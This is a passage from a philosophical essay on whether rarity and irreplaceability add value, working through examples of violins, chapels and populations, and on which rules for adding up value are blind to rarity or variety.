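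James's account applies less well to things that don't breed. A Stradivarius violin has no progenitive value, and while 650 of them exist, the survival of the kind doesn't depend on any single one. If each violin is nevertheless more valuable for its own sake because so few remain, James's account doesn't explain why. It also doesn't explain why the end of a kind is bad, which Bradley tries to explain by appealing to diversity.

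### The last speaker

Languages and cultures resemble species in some of these respects. Suppose a language has only two speakers, both elderly, and either could teach it to a child. Each has something like progenitive value. This value need not collapse when one dies, because the survivor can still teach, but it does collapse if nobody wants to learn. The language may then last only as long as the survivor, though some would say it is already dead if there is nobody to speak it with.

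Recordings change what depends on that person. If a later generation could relearn the language from the charitable fund's 100 hours of tape, the tapes have something like progenitive value. But much less depends on them if a university safely holds another 2,400 hours. We can explain this difference by what people could recover without the fund's tapes, so we don't need to suppose that rarity makes a tape better.

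Lifeworld value is easier to describe for people than for rhinos. James imagines Alfred, the last of his people, who keeps his mother's ring and a lucky pebble from a childhood holiday by his bed. When he dies, the ring and the pebble remain, but the meaning they had for him is lost. Recordings might preserve a description of his people's gestures and omens, but nobody would still live by them.

The philosopher Neil Levy's "assimilation machine" thought experiment tests whether any of this matters apart from welfare. As Baum and Owe describe it, the machine painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. They may be better off afterwards, and nobody dies, but their culture disappears. Baum and Owe share Levy's sense that something bad has happened. Levy argues that when many other cultures remain, the value of diversity is too small to explain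 that sense, which is Sober's argument applied to cultures.

The loss of lifeworlds may explain it better, because a particular way of experiencing things disappears, not just one culture out of thousands. But the example is hard to judge because real assimilation has often been forced and painful, and people who dislike the machine may be reacting to that. A defender of welfare sums can say that if everyone truly chose the change and gained from it, nothing is left to regret. Someone who still regrets it has to hold that those meanings were worth keeping even though the people who lived by them were happy to give them up.

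## If rarity adds value, is there a reason to destroy the duplicates?

If rarity amplifies the value of good things, a Stradivarius becomes more valuable each time another one is lost. In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford argues that this conflicts with the more widely held idea that there is always some reason to bring about more value. Together, the two ideas imply that there is some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 Stradivarius instruments, because the survivor would then be unique.

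### Bradford's dilemma

A reason to destroy the duplicates could be outweighed, and Bradford accepts that the value of the other 649 instruments would count heavily against destroying them. The objection is that there is no reason at all to destroy them, not even an outweighed one, just as there is no reason to kill all but one of the blue whales or demolish all but one of the Mayan temples.

Bradford first looks for harmless ways to promote uniqueness. Printing more copies of a misprinted stamp only makes it less rare, as the Post Office found in 1962. Another way is to make new things that differ from everything else. People do prefer handmade pots to factory plates, but they value the potter's creativity, and the difference is a by-product. Someone who repaints the front door of an identical suburban house wants a home that suits them, and wouldn't accept just any difference. A third way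 is to make an unusual thing stand out more. Painting green and white stripes on a Stradivarius would do this, but nobody has a reason to paint them. Destroying the other instruments would also make it stand out.

One reply is that uniqueness adds very little value. The reason to destroy the duplicates would then be too weak to notice, so people's sense that there is no such reason would prove little. But although musicians carry the existing violins in taxis, people would go to far greater lengths to protect the last one. Bradford would "take a bullet for it", though perhaps not for one of several. If the strength of the reasons to protect a thing matches the amount of value in it, a tiny increase in value cannot explain why those reasons become so much stronger.

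### When destruction raises the total

Whether destroying violins would be an improvement overall depends on how fast their value rises as they become rarer. Suppose there are n equally good violins, each worth v(n), so that together they are worth n × v(n). Destroying some of them raises the total only if n × v(n) is higher for the smaller number. Going from 650 violins to one therefore raises it only if the last violin is worth more than 650 times as much as each was before. (A dealer who owned every copy of a stamp could use the same sum, with prices in place of values, to decide whether to burn some.)

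The table shows three possibilities. In each case the last violin is worth 100 units.

| Value of each violin | Each of 650 | Total for 650 | Total for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/n^1.5 | 0.006 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100/n | 0.15 | 100 | 100 |
| 100/√n | 3.9 | 2,550 | 100 |

In the first row, destroying 649 violins multiplies the total by about 25, which is hard to believe.

Callicott claims that a deer's preciousness is inversely proportional to the population. If so, reducing a herd of 650 to a single breeding pair would not lower the deer's total value, so any benefit to something else, even one extra wildflower, would justify the cull.

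In a passage that appears in the blog post *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008), Callicott applied "the same logic" to people. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, and he called the population of the time, more than four billion, a global disaster for the rest of nature. If each person's value is inversely proportional to the population, four billion people have the same total value as four thousand, so the formula does not by itself support a smaller population. The case for one has to come from the harm people do to other species. The formula only removes the value of the extra people, which would otherwise count against a smaller population.

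The third row is more promising for the view that rarity amplifies value. The last violin is worth about 25 times as much as one of 650, but destroying the others reduces the total value by 96%. So rarity can add a lot of value to a violin without making it better to destroy the others.

This works less well when few are left. On the same formula, each of the last two violins is worth 71 units and a sole survivor is worth 100. Burning one of the pair destroys 71 units but adds 29 to the other, so the reason in favour is about two-fifths as strong as the reason against. That is much too strong for Bradford, who thinks there is no reason in favour. A different curve would not solve the problem. A smaller gain for the survivor would weaken the reason to burn one, but the last violin would then stand out less from the last two. With a larger gain, losing the first of the pair would matter less,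 and it would not matter at all if the survivor's value doubled.

A defender might say that people have a duty not to destroy valuable things, whatever good would come of it, but an accidental fire violates no duty. If a fire destroyed one of the last two violins, the amplifier view would still imply that 29 of the 71 units lost had been regained as extra value in the other, which few people would find consoling.

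### A reply from marginal value

The dilemma depends on the assumption that the strength of the reasons to protect a thing matches its value. Someone who wants to promote value can reject this, because they care about how much difference protecting the thing makes. They should consider the violin's marginal value, just as someone deciding whether to give up a bucket of water should consider how many other buckets they have.

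Suppose n violins are together worth 100n/(n + 1). One is then worth 50, two are worth about 67, and 650 are worth just under 100. Losing the last violin lowers the total by 50, which is over 200,000 times the loss of about 0.0002 from losing one of 650. But the total rises with every additional violin, so destroying one never helps.

If the value belongs to the violins as a group, there is no reason to destroy one, not even a reason that is outweighed. If we instead divided the total equally among them, each of the last two would be worth 33 units and a sole survivor would be worth 50. That would return us to the amplifier view, and the survivor's gain of 17 units would again count in favour of burning the other. The reply therefore depends on the holistic reading of Moore's organic unities, on which the parts keep the same value and the whole adds more.

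This particular curve is too steep, since it implies that losing 600 of the 650 violins would cost less than 2% of their total value. But other curves would do. Bradford suggests that the strength of the reasons to protect each remaining object looks roughly like 100/x, where x is the number left. That gives 100 for the last violin, 50 for each of the last two and 0.15 for each of 650. Bradford intends this as a curve for reasons, not for amounts of value. Someone who wants to promote value can nevertheless get exactly the same strengths by making the group worth

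100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The nth violin then adds 100/n. All 650 are worth about 705 units, and losing 600 of them costs about 256, or 36%.

This option, which Bradford does not discuss, seems to escape the dilemma. Someone who takes it can hold that there is always some reason to promote value, that the last violin deserves far more protection than the others do now, and that there is no reason to destroy any of them.

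The drawback is that rarity never makes a violin more valuable, but only makes its loss worse. Anyone who feels that the last Stradivarius is more precious in itself is mistaken on this view, as Maria may be about Tukul in *Rarity and Endangerment*. The reply therefore does not support the claim that uniqueness enhances a thing's final value. Bradford thinks that people who want to promote value should give up that claim anyway. With this reply, they can do so and still explain why the last violin needs special care.

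The two views also disagree about another of Bradford's examples, the discovery of life on another planet. If being the only living planet makes Earth more valuable, the discovery would be partly bad news, because Earth would be less valuable than people had thought. On the marginal view, it would be good news, because a second living planet adds some value and a catastrophe on Earth would no longer end all life.

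Marginal values can still reward destruction if people judge a project only by the value it adds. On the square-root curve used earlier for recordings, the charitable fund's tapes added only about 202 units to a university's much larger collection. If the university's archive burned down, restoring the fund's tapes would add 2,000. By this measure, the fund's performance would improve about tenfold, although the total value of the recordings would fall from 10,000 to 2,000. Its trustees would have the same perverse incentive as a trader whose stock of a rare animal gains value as the wild population shrinks. To avoid this, the trustees should compare the total value of each outcome.

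### Fewer people, fewer violins

Philosophers have developed rules of this kind mostly for populations of people. In *Value and population size* (1983), Hurka proposed that adding people does more good when there are few than when there are many. According to Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991), Hurka supported the idea by pointing to the effort people make to save the last few members of an endangered species. The general idea is much older. Baum and Owe quote Aquinas as saying that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. If the first angel is worth 100 units, a second adds 5 and a stone adds 10, then the angel and stone are worth 110 units together, compared with 105 for the two angels.

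Hudson (1987) replied in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* that Hurka's theory is open to almost all the objections that defeat average utilitarianism. The most important here is that adding something good can make the total worse, which would bring back the reason to destroy duplicates.

Suppose we value a collection of violins by multiplying their average quality by a number that grows more and more slowly: 1 for one violin, 1.5 for two, 1.75 for three, and so on towards 2. Two violins of quality 10 are worth 15. If someone finds a third violin, of quality 1, the average falls to 7 and the collection is worth only 12.25. The owner would have a reason to burn the new violin even though it is good, just less so than the others.

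Sider avoids this by ranking the items from best to worst, counting the best in full, dividing the value of the second by some number r greater than 1, the third by r², and so on. If r is 2, the three violins are worth 10 + 5 + 0.25 = 15.25, slightly more than the original two. Adding a good item always raises the total. The new item moves everything worse than it down one place, but each existing place then holds something at least as good as before, and the list gains one more place at the end.

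Sider offered the formula only to show that Hudson's objection did not defeat every theory of this kind. He did not accept it as a way to value people's lives, partly because of its extreme implications for how welfare should be distributed. The formula counts the best-off person's welfare in full and gives almost no weight to the welfare of someone far down the list. Such unequal weighting is less of a problem for violins, which have no claim to equal treatment.

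The formula needs one change before it can deal with rare things, because Sider's total covers everyone who ever exists. To give the last Javan rhino extra weight, the formula has to depend on how many are alive at a given time. If an assessor counted every Javan rhino that had ever lived, the last would be one more on a very long list, and its existence would hardly matter.

A more recent version is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill is developing with Christian Tarsney. One of its starting points is that the first creation of Michelangelo's *David* had more value than any replica, and that each further replica adds less. Under the theory, the same is true of experiences, so the combined value of very similar experiences rises more and more slowly as their number grows and never passes a certain limit.

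In replies to critics, published under the same title, MacAskill says that a second copy of a wonderful experience would still add almost as much value as the first. On the version he favours, further copies add much less value only when there are already very many. If the value of violins followed a similar curve, there would be hardly more reason to protect the last Stradivarius than one of 650. To capture the value of scarce goods, the curve must flatten much earlier, and the example of the *David* suggests that it should start to flatten with the first replica.

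### Is promoting value the right response?

Another way out is to limit the duty to promote value. Perhaps promoting a rare thing only means keeping it in existence. That would remove the reason to destroy anything, but it needs an explanation of why rare things are an exception, since people normally have reason to produce more of what is good. One possible explanation is that nobody can produce more uniqueness. Bradford replies that people can, by destroying the duplicates.

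An anonymous reviewer suggested to Bradford that the duty might apply to moral value but not to aesthetic or historical value. Knowledge is valuable, for instance, but that does not obviously give people a reason to produce as much of it as possible. Bradford answers that the value of rare things is not always aesthetic. The beauty of a Shakespeare play belongs to the play, not to a particular printed copy, and sea turtles matter for more than how they look. It also seems good that such things exist, and it is hard to accept this while denying that there is any reason to bring them about.

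A third option is to say that value can call for responses such as respect or admiration, as well as promotion. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think it is a mistake to assume that preferring and promoting are the only appropriate responses. A violin's rarity could then be a reason to treasure it without being a reason to make it rarer. Bradford is sympathetic to this view but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. A theory should explain why a pleasant holiday, unlike a rare violin, is something to take rather than respect, and why the reasons to protect a violin become so much stronger when it is the last one. Bradford's own explanation is that things like the last violin have irreplaceable value, which depends on properties that nothing new could have.

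Widening the range of responses to value can explain why the owner of the last Stradivarius should cherish that particular violin, which the marginal view leaves out. It is less help to a museum that can afford to fireproof only one of two rooms, one holding the last Stradivarius and the other holding ten good modern violins. The museum has to decide how much worse one loss would be than the other, and knowing that both rooms contain things worth cherishing does not settle that.

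## What is lost when an irreplaceable thing is replaced by something better?

In Bradford's Sistine Chapel example, a demon destroys the chapel and people replace it with one full of more impressive art. Suppose the old chapel was worth 100 units and the new one is worth 120. If value is only an amount, the world is 20 units better off and there is nothing to regret. On that view, the Vatican would even have had a reason to demolish the old chapel if that was the only way to get the new one.

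A sum of welfare would include the grief of people who loved the old chapel, but only by subtracting it from the pleasure that others take in the new one. The sum would not show whether the people grieving have lost anything worth grieving over.

### Properties that nothing new can have

Most properties can turn up again in new things. Someone who skips dessert today can make up for the lost pleasure by having one tomorrow. But no new work will ever have the property of having been painted by Michelangelo, though several existing works do. Bradford calls such properties unreinstantiable. Almost everything has some of them, including a penny with its own history of dents and scratches, but a thing has irreplaceable value only if its value rests on them. The penny's history doesn't make it valuable, whereas the Sistine Chapel ceiling is valuable partly because Michelangelo painted it.

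On Bradford's account, people have a reason to produce more of an ordinary good, such as pleasure, but nobody can produce more Michelangelos, so the only way to promote their value is to keep the existing ones. Artists still have reasons to paint, which Bradford attributes to the value of art and creative activity. New paintings become irreplaceable as a by-product, and the world is no better merely because it contains more irreplaceable things.

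Bradford admits that this explanation is incomplete. If nobody can make another Michelangelo, nobody has a reason to try, but it doesn't follow that people should cherish the ones that exist or mourn the ones that don't.

### Too many goods, or too much that is irreplaceable

The account seems to require a very long list of basic goods. Fred Astaire's tap shoes, a fragment of the *Titanic* and a button from a First World War uniform are all irreplaceable, and each seems to be valuable because of a different historical fact. Bradford shortens the list by adding a property between the historical fact and the value. A chair is antique because it was made in the 17th century, and it is good because it is antique. Being antique could then be one of fairly few good-making properties, along with, for example, showing great talent.

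This reply creates a new problem, because new things can also have the properties on the shorter list. Anything becomes antique eventually, and the new chapel also shows great talent. If the old chapel was good because it showed great talent, the new one is good in the same way and to a greater degree. Bradford has to add that it matters *whose* talent a building shows, but the layered account doesn't explain why. In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford treated having been painted by Monet as good-making in itself, which avoids the problem but brings back the long list.

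A second objection is that everything valuable may turn out to be irreplaceable. Suppose Nathan enjoys a beautiful sunset. Its colours depend partly on specks of dust in the clouds, and each speck has a history that nothing else could have. Bradford replies that a property like this matters only if it is central to what makes the thing good. Different dust would have produced an equally beautiful sunset. But the dirt that has built up on an early 19th-century chair gives it a patina, and identical-looking dirt applied last year would give it only a fake one.

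Bradford accepts that some passing moments are irreplaceable. If Nathan is watching the sunset with a dying friend for the last time, the friend's company is central to the value of the experience, and Nathan is right to wish the moment could last. Bradford leaves open how central a property must be for an experience to be irreplaceable.

### How much irreplaceable value is worth

Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy *Make a Wish Cottage*, a sentimental painting by Thomas Kinkade, unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life, which would lower your welfare by at least 100 units a day. The painting is irreplaceable, but hardly anyone would think you should accept. This is a problem for the view that irreplaceable value differs in kind from ordinary value, if that view implies that no amount of welfare could outweigh it.

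Bradford agrees, because irreplaceable value comes in amounts that can be compared with other goods. A Kinkade has less of it than Monet's *Water Lilies*, for which some people might accept the gruel. Irreplaceable value also has a *degree*, which rises as fewer things share the relevant property. The last Stradivarius has a higher degree of irreplaceable value than one of 650, even if the amount is the same. The extra reason to protect the last violin comes from this degree, so Bradford can say that burning the others adds no value to it.

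To decide, someone would need to know how amount and degree combine. Bradford asks whether to save a mediocre Monet or a work of genius by a living artist, but leaves the answer for another time. The account therefore gives reasons to hesitate before replacing the Sistine Chapel, but no measure of how much better the new chapel would have to be.

### Cohen, Matthes and Grau

Cohen's defence of existing value protects more than Bradford's. Cohen objected to treating a statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", to be discarded when a slightly better vessel becomes available. For him, it matters that the valuable thing exists, however recently someone made it. He thought there was a reason not to scrape the pigment off even a five-minute-old painting to make a better one.

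Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that Cohen's principle makes too many things irreplaceable. Suppose you pick some flowers in a field of equally beautiful ones, and a child steals them. You can pick another bunch and have nothing to regret, although each stolen flower was an existing thing of value. The principle also leaves out some irreplaceable things, because it applies only to things whose value depends on their own qualities. An ugly bracelet from a friend has no such value, yet no other bracelet could replace it. Cohen could call the bracelet's value personal, but that doesn't explain the value of antiquities, which matter to people with no personal connection to them.

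Matthes proposes a stricter test, under which a thing is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Two Warhol prints from the same series might be valuable in exactly the same way. If so, neither is irreplaceable, although burning one would still be very bad. Bradford replies that a collector can replace a lost print but the world cannot, because nobody can make a new Warhol.

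The two tests suit different decisions. Someone who can carry only one of the prints out of a burning gallery needs to know whether existing things can substitute for each other. These prints can, so the person may as well take the nearer one. But if someone wants to burn a print and commission a new picture, the relevant test is whether anything new could make up for the loss.

Christopher Grau's 2004 paper on unique value is closer to Matthes on this point. In a passage that Bradford quotes, Grau traces unique value to relational properties that no other object shares. That fits the bracelet, but having been painted by Michelangelo would not make the ceiling unique in this sense, because he painted other things. Bradford requires only that nothing new could have the property.

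Matthes also questions whether irreplaceability is what makes historical things valuable. On this view, they are valuable because they connect people with significant parts of the past, which some replaceable things can also do. Matthes adds that there is no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it. If so, the main loss in the chapel's destruction is that people can no longer stand under a ceiling that Michelangelo painted. An economist could count much of that as lost welfare.

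### Value to one person and value to everyone

Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his career and would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for one with the same shape and grime. "I want *my* eraser, with its history," he wrote. Bradford calls this personal irreplaceable value and gives the example of a four-year-old's drawing on a parent's fridge. Other people may have reasons to look after the drawing, but for the parent's sake, not the drawing's. The Sistine Chapel has impersonal irreplaceable value, which gives everyone reasons to preserve it.

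A sum of welfare can include most of the personal value of irreplaceable things, because the parent is worse off without the drawing. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, tries to explain the whole bias towards existing things in a similar way. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking those attachments hurts. The bias is also worth having, because someone always ready to trade in their spouse for a slightly better one would probably be less happy than someone content with what they had. Quigley notes that a sophisticated maximizer of value could accept all this.

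Attachment gives us no reason to preserve things that nobody is attached to. Yet Nebel thinks there would be a reason to preserve a wilderness that no human has ever touched, even if a more beautiful one could take its place. Nebel suggests that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that destroying such a thing is usually bad *for it*. The new chapel cannot make up for the loss of the old one, because building it does nothing for the old one. Never building the new chapel would not be bad for it either, since it would never exist.

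Nebel's view explains why losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to create one. It also avoids an awkward result of Cohen's principle, which seems to give people a reason to preserve chalk drawings on pavements forever, because a drawing may not benefit from lasting longer than the artist intended. But the view applies to chapels only if things can go well or badly for a building, which many people would deny. Without that assumption, it applies to people and perhaps animals, but not to art.

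### Is this status quo bias?

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers rebelled, mainly because they wanted to keep the old drink. Psychologists and economists call this preference for the current state of affairs *status quo bias*, and many consider it irrational. Reluctance to replace the Sistine Chapel might be another example.

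The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the Reversal Test to detect irrational opposition to change. Under the test, someone who opposes change in both directions should explain why the present level happens to be best. Someone who refuses to exchange the Sistine Chapel for either a better or a worse chapel seems to fail, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Sistine Chapel's present quality were ideal.

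Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, answers on behalf of Cohen's principle. The chapel's quality need not be ideal, because both exchanges would destroy an existing thing of value, and that is a reason against each. This reason can be outweighed, and it doesn't support every existing arrangement. Suppose a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents and no cost. Many people would say the mere fact that Britons now drive on the left is no reason to refuse.

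This answer helps only those who already accept Cohen's principle. Nebel offers no new argument for the principle, and the test was meant to challenge people whose only argument is their attachment to what exists. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the problem by holding that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it. The chapel's defenders could then appeal to what the chapel is like, without treating its mere existence as a point in its favour.

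### Charging for each loss

An objective could include this concern by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a treasure is lost. Suppose the old chapel is worth 100, the new one 120, and the penalty is 30. Replacing the old chapel then scores 120 − 30 = 90, so it is better to keep it. A new chapel worth more than 130 would justify demolition. If a demon has already destroyed the old chapel, building the new one still makes sense, because it raises the score from −30 to 90. But 90 is less than the original 100, so there is something to regret even though the art is better.

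The charge protects the old chapel only because it penalizes losses without rewarding creation. If being irreplaceable instead added 30 to any chapel's value, the old chapel would be worth 130, but the new one would be worth 150, since it will also be irreplaceable once it exists. The old one would then have to be replaced. Bradford's claim that the world gains nothing from having more irreplaceable things supports this asymmetry between loss and creation, and so does Nebel's view that destruction is bad for the thing destroyed.

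The outcome then depends on the size of the charge. With a charge of 10, the old chapel would be replaced, and with a charge of 20, the two options would tie. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen tells readers not to expect him to say how far this consideration should prevail over others. A flat charge of 30 would also overprotect minor works, since a painting worth 1 would be worth replacing only with something worth more than 31. Charging 30% of a thing's value would avoid this, and the percentage could rise as fewer things of the kind remained, in line with Bradford's idea of degree.

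Any deduction for destruction makes the score depend on history as well as on what exists now. A world that has always had the new chapel scores 120, while a world that demolished the old one to build it scores 90. O'Brien (2021) devised a case in *Conservatism Reconsidered* to test whether history matters in this way. As Quigley describes it, the case compares a history in which a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment with one in which it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for the same length of time in both histories, but is destroyed only in the first. O'Brien argues that a preference for the second history favours Cohen's principle over ordinary theories of value, at least for people who share Cohen's attitude, whereas Cohen's own examples do not.

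Quigley grants that some people have this preference but doubts that it explains much. Someone who would replace anything for a tiny gain seems unreasonable, but someone who saw no difference between the two histories would not.

The charge also creates a problem with restoration. Suppose someone could bring back the original chapel, but only by demolishing the new one. Even if the original's return cancels the first charge, demolishing the new one adds another, so restoration scores 100 − 30 = 70, compared with 90 for keeping the new chapel. Nebel and Quigley both think that conservatives should often want the original back. A charge based on attachment could give that result. If many people still miss the old chapel and nobody is yet attached to the new one, demolishing the new one adds no charge and restoration scores 100. After a few generations, people might be attached to the new chapel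 instead, and the answer might be reversed.

### Destroying one to save two

A harder problem arises when every option involves a loss. Suppose a fire will destroy two chapels unless firefighters stop it from spreading by blowing up a third, which is worth 100. The table shows the total loss, including any charges, when the other two are worth 100 each and when they are worth 40 each.

| Charge | Blow up the third chapel | Let two worth 100 each burn | Let two worth 40 each burn |
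|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| 30 for every loss | 130 | 260 | 140 |
| 30 for deliberate destruction only | 130 | 200 | 80 |
| 150 for deliberate destruction only | 250 | 200 | 80 |

If every loss carries the same penalty, the firefighters should blow up the third chapel in both cases, even when this saves two lesser chapels worth only 80 together. They would not do so in that case without the penalty, so a rule meant to protect great works makes it easier to sacrifice one.

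Cohen would have had a further objection to using a chapel as a firebreak, which looks like a clear example of treating a valuable thing merely as a means to promoting value. According to Nebel, Cohen thought people have a reason not to do this, and so he contrasted his view with consequentialism, on which obligations depend only on the value of outcomes. The philosopher Ralf Bader has argued, however, that Cohen's principle is best understood as a claim about which outcomes are better. On that reading, it is hard to see why one loss should count for more than two.

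Charging only for deliberate destruction fits Cohen's own description better. A charge of 30 stops the firefighters from sacrificing the great chapel for two lesser ones, but not for two equally good ones. Preventing that requires a charge of more than 100. At 150, the firefighters must let two equally good chapels burn rather than sacrifice one, and critics of status quo bias would say that they are making the familiar mistake of treating harm they allow as less serious than harm they do. At that charge, the Vatican also could not replace the old chapel with anything worth less than 250.

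Charging only for deliberate destruction also fails to explain regret. If lightning had destroyed the Sistine Chapel, there would be no charge, so the new chapel would leave the world 20 units better off with nothing to mourn. An objective could combine a charge of 30 for every loss with a further 150 for deliberate destruction. Blowing up the third chapel would then lower the total by 280, while letting two equally good ones burn would lower it by 260. The firefighters would therefore be forbidden to blow up the third chapel, and there would still be a reason to mourn one struck by lightning. But if three equally good chapels were at risk instead of two, letting them burn would lower the total by 390, and the firefighters would again have to blow up the other one.

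## Which rules for adding up value are blind to rarity, and what does the cure cost?

A penalty for each lost chapel protects existing chapels, but it doesn't help a planner choose between building ten different chapels and building ten copies of the best one. If the planner scores each chapel for quality, the copies win whether the planner adds or averages the scores. The same problem arises with people's lives. MacAskill points out that almost every prominent rule for comparing populations satisfies two harmless-looking principles, which together imply that copies of the best life are better than a variety of good ones.

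### Three copies of the best life

The first principle is Pareto. If the same people exist in two outcomes, and nobody is worse off and somebody is better off in the second, then the second is better. The other principle is anonymity. Two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are and whatever their lives are like.

The proof in Forethought's April 2026 draft has two steps. Suppose a painter, a shepherd and a chess player have lives with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10.

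1. Raise the painter and the shepherd to 10 while they go on leading the same sorts of life. By Pareto, this is an improvement.
2. Replace all three with exact copies of the chess player, each at 10. There are still three people at 10, so by anonymity this outcome is just as good as the previous one.

Three identical chess players are therefore better than the original trio, and the argument works for any number of people. MacAskill thinks people could face this choice in practice if they learn to create digital minds, because they could then find the mind that gets the most welfare from a given amount of resources and copy it endlessly.

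Variety disappears at step 2, so anyone who values it must reject anonymity in this strong form. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, start from a weaker form, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who leads which life. Someone who values variety can accept that, since swapping people leaves the collection of lives unchanged. But the weak form implies the strong one when combined with their version of Pareto, which adds that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Anyone who thinks the world is worse without an undiscovered beetle, even if no one is worse off, rejects that addition.

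Valuing variety also requires giving up the more familiar part of Pareto, which says that a change makes the world better if everybody gains. Suppose the painter and the shepherd could both take up chess, which would raise all three people's welfare to 11. If variety matters enough, this could make the world worse even though everybody gains. MacAskill keeps restricted versions of both principles, which apply only when the types of life stay the same.

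### Averages of works and of kinds

Averages are also blind to rarity. Suppose a museum owns ten prints from the same plate, each of quality 9, and someone offers it a unique work of quality 6. Accepting the work would lower the average from 9 to 96/11, or about 8.73, while adding an eleventh print would leave it at 9. The unique work would raise total quality from 90 to 96, but another print would raise it to 99.

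An average depends on what else exists, but not on how rare those things are. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of a family choosing between helping a disabled child and having a second child. If the family helps the child, the parent has welfare 6 and the child 5. If it has a second child, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Now add Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare is the same either way. If his life was worth 4, helping the child gives the higher average, 5 rather than 4. If his life was worth −10, having the second child gives the higher average, 1/2 rather than 1/3. To choose by the average, the family would need to know how happy Euclid was, but not whether anybody else had ever lived a life like theirs.

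One repair is to average within each kind and then add up the averages. The museum would score 9 for its prints and 6 for the unique work, 15 in all, so losing the last example of a kind would lower the score a lot. But the score would still be 15 if nine of the ten prints burned.

Kinds also need fixed boundaries. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) examine a rule of this form that adds up the average welfare of each generation. Suppose two people in an early generation have welfare levels of 21 and 31, and one person in a later generation has 11. The averages, 26 and 11, add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in the later generation, and everyone is one unit worse off. The averages become 30 and 15, so the score rises to 45 although all three people have lost. A museum could likewise raise its score by moving a print from a category where it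 is below average to one where it is above average.

### What an expected total leaves out

Totals can also miss differences in a species' chance of survival. Suppose a species lives in two populations, each with a 50% chance of lasting the century. If they share a valley, the same fire or disease might kill both, so suppose they survive or die together. The species then has a 50% chance of surviving. If they live on separate islands, suppose their fates are independent. The chance that both die is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the species has a 75% chance of surviving.

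| Situation | Expected number of surviving populations | Chance that the species survives | Expected value if a second survivor is worth half as much as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same valley, 50% each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Separate islands, 50% each | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Separate islands, 45% each | 0.9 | About 0.70 | About 0.80 |

The expected number is the same in the first two rows, so someone who cared only about that number would see no reason to separate the populations. If the islands were slightly more dangerous than the valley, as in the third row, that person would have a reason to keep the populations together.

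The last column is still an expected value, calculated by assigning 1 to the first surviving population and 0.5 to the second, then multiplying by the probabilities as usual. The mistake therefore comes from treating two populations as worth exactly twice as much as one, rather than from taking expectations.

Counting welfare over a longer period can also correct this blindness to rarity. If one surviving population would eventually spread across the whole range, the number of animals in later centuries depends mostly on whether any population survives. An expected total that included those later animals would favour the islands by roughly three to two, but an assessor who stopped counting in 2100 would miss this.

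Separating the populations makes sense even if they are identical, so it doesn't by itself give a reason to value variety. Variety adds some insurance, because populations that differ are less likely to fail for the same reason. In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) imagines a society that can send out either many space colonies whose founders are genetic copies of each other or fewer colonies whose founders are all different. To remove the insurance advantage, Livermore stipulates that the copied colonies would still be more numerous in expectation and have more total welfare, and that the colonists would not mind being copies. Livermore still sees a reason to prefer the varied colonies, which is that they would contain a wider range of experience. Of these considerations, only the last conflicts with adding up welfare.

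### Why valuing variety breaks separability

The conflict with addition is unavoidable. Suppose someone who values variety prefers owning one copy each of two works, A and B, to owning two copies of either.

Separability requires us to ignore whatever two options have in common. The mixed pair and the two copies of A share an A, so if the mixed pair is better, B alone must be better than A alone. The mixed pair and the two copies of B share a B, so if the mixed pair is better there too, A alone must be better than B alone. These conclusions contradict each other, so no separable rule can rank the mixed pair above both the two copies of A and the two copies of B.

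Blackorby and colleagues show how little separability leaves. They combine it with Pareto, anonymity and the requirement that trade-offs be gradual. They also assume that every population has a critical level, the welfare at which adding one more person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The only rules that satisfy all these conditions have the form

V = [g(u₁) − g(c)] + [g(u₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(c)]

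where u₁ to uₙ are the people's levels of welfare, c is the critical level, and g is a function that rises with welfare but may give extra weight to people who are badly off. If g makes no adjustment and c is zero, this is total welfare.

Separability requires the critical level, c, to be constant. Adding a person at the critical level produces an outcome exactly as good as the original. Everyone else is the same in both outcomes, so under separability their number and welfare can't affect the comparison, and the same level must be critical for every population. With c at 2, helping the first child scores 7 and having a second scores 6, and Euclid's life adds the same amount to both scores. But the millionth copy of a life also adds exactly as much as the first.

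Separability has much in its favour. Blackorby and colleagues imagine colonists who have permanently lost contact with Earth and must make an important decision. It seems odd that the right choice should depend on how many people live on Earth, and the colonists could not find out anyway. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived the same family of rules from a condition called "independence of the utilities of the dead".

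But separable rules also have problems unrelated to rarity. If c is zero, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent lives, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A positive c avoids this but can make adding one suffering person better than adding several people with decent lives. If c is 30, one person at −30 contributes −60, while four people at 10 contribute −80. Blackorby and colleagues accept results like this and defend positive critical levels.

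### Counting everything together

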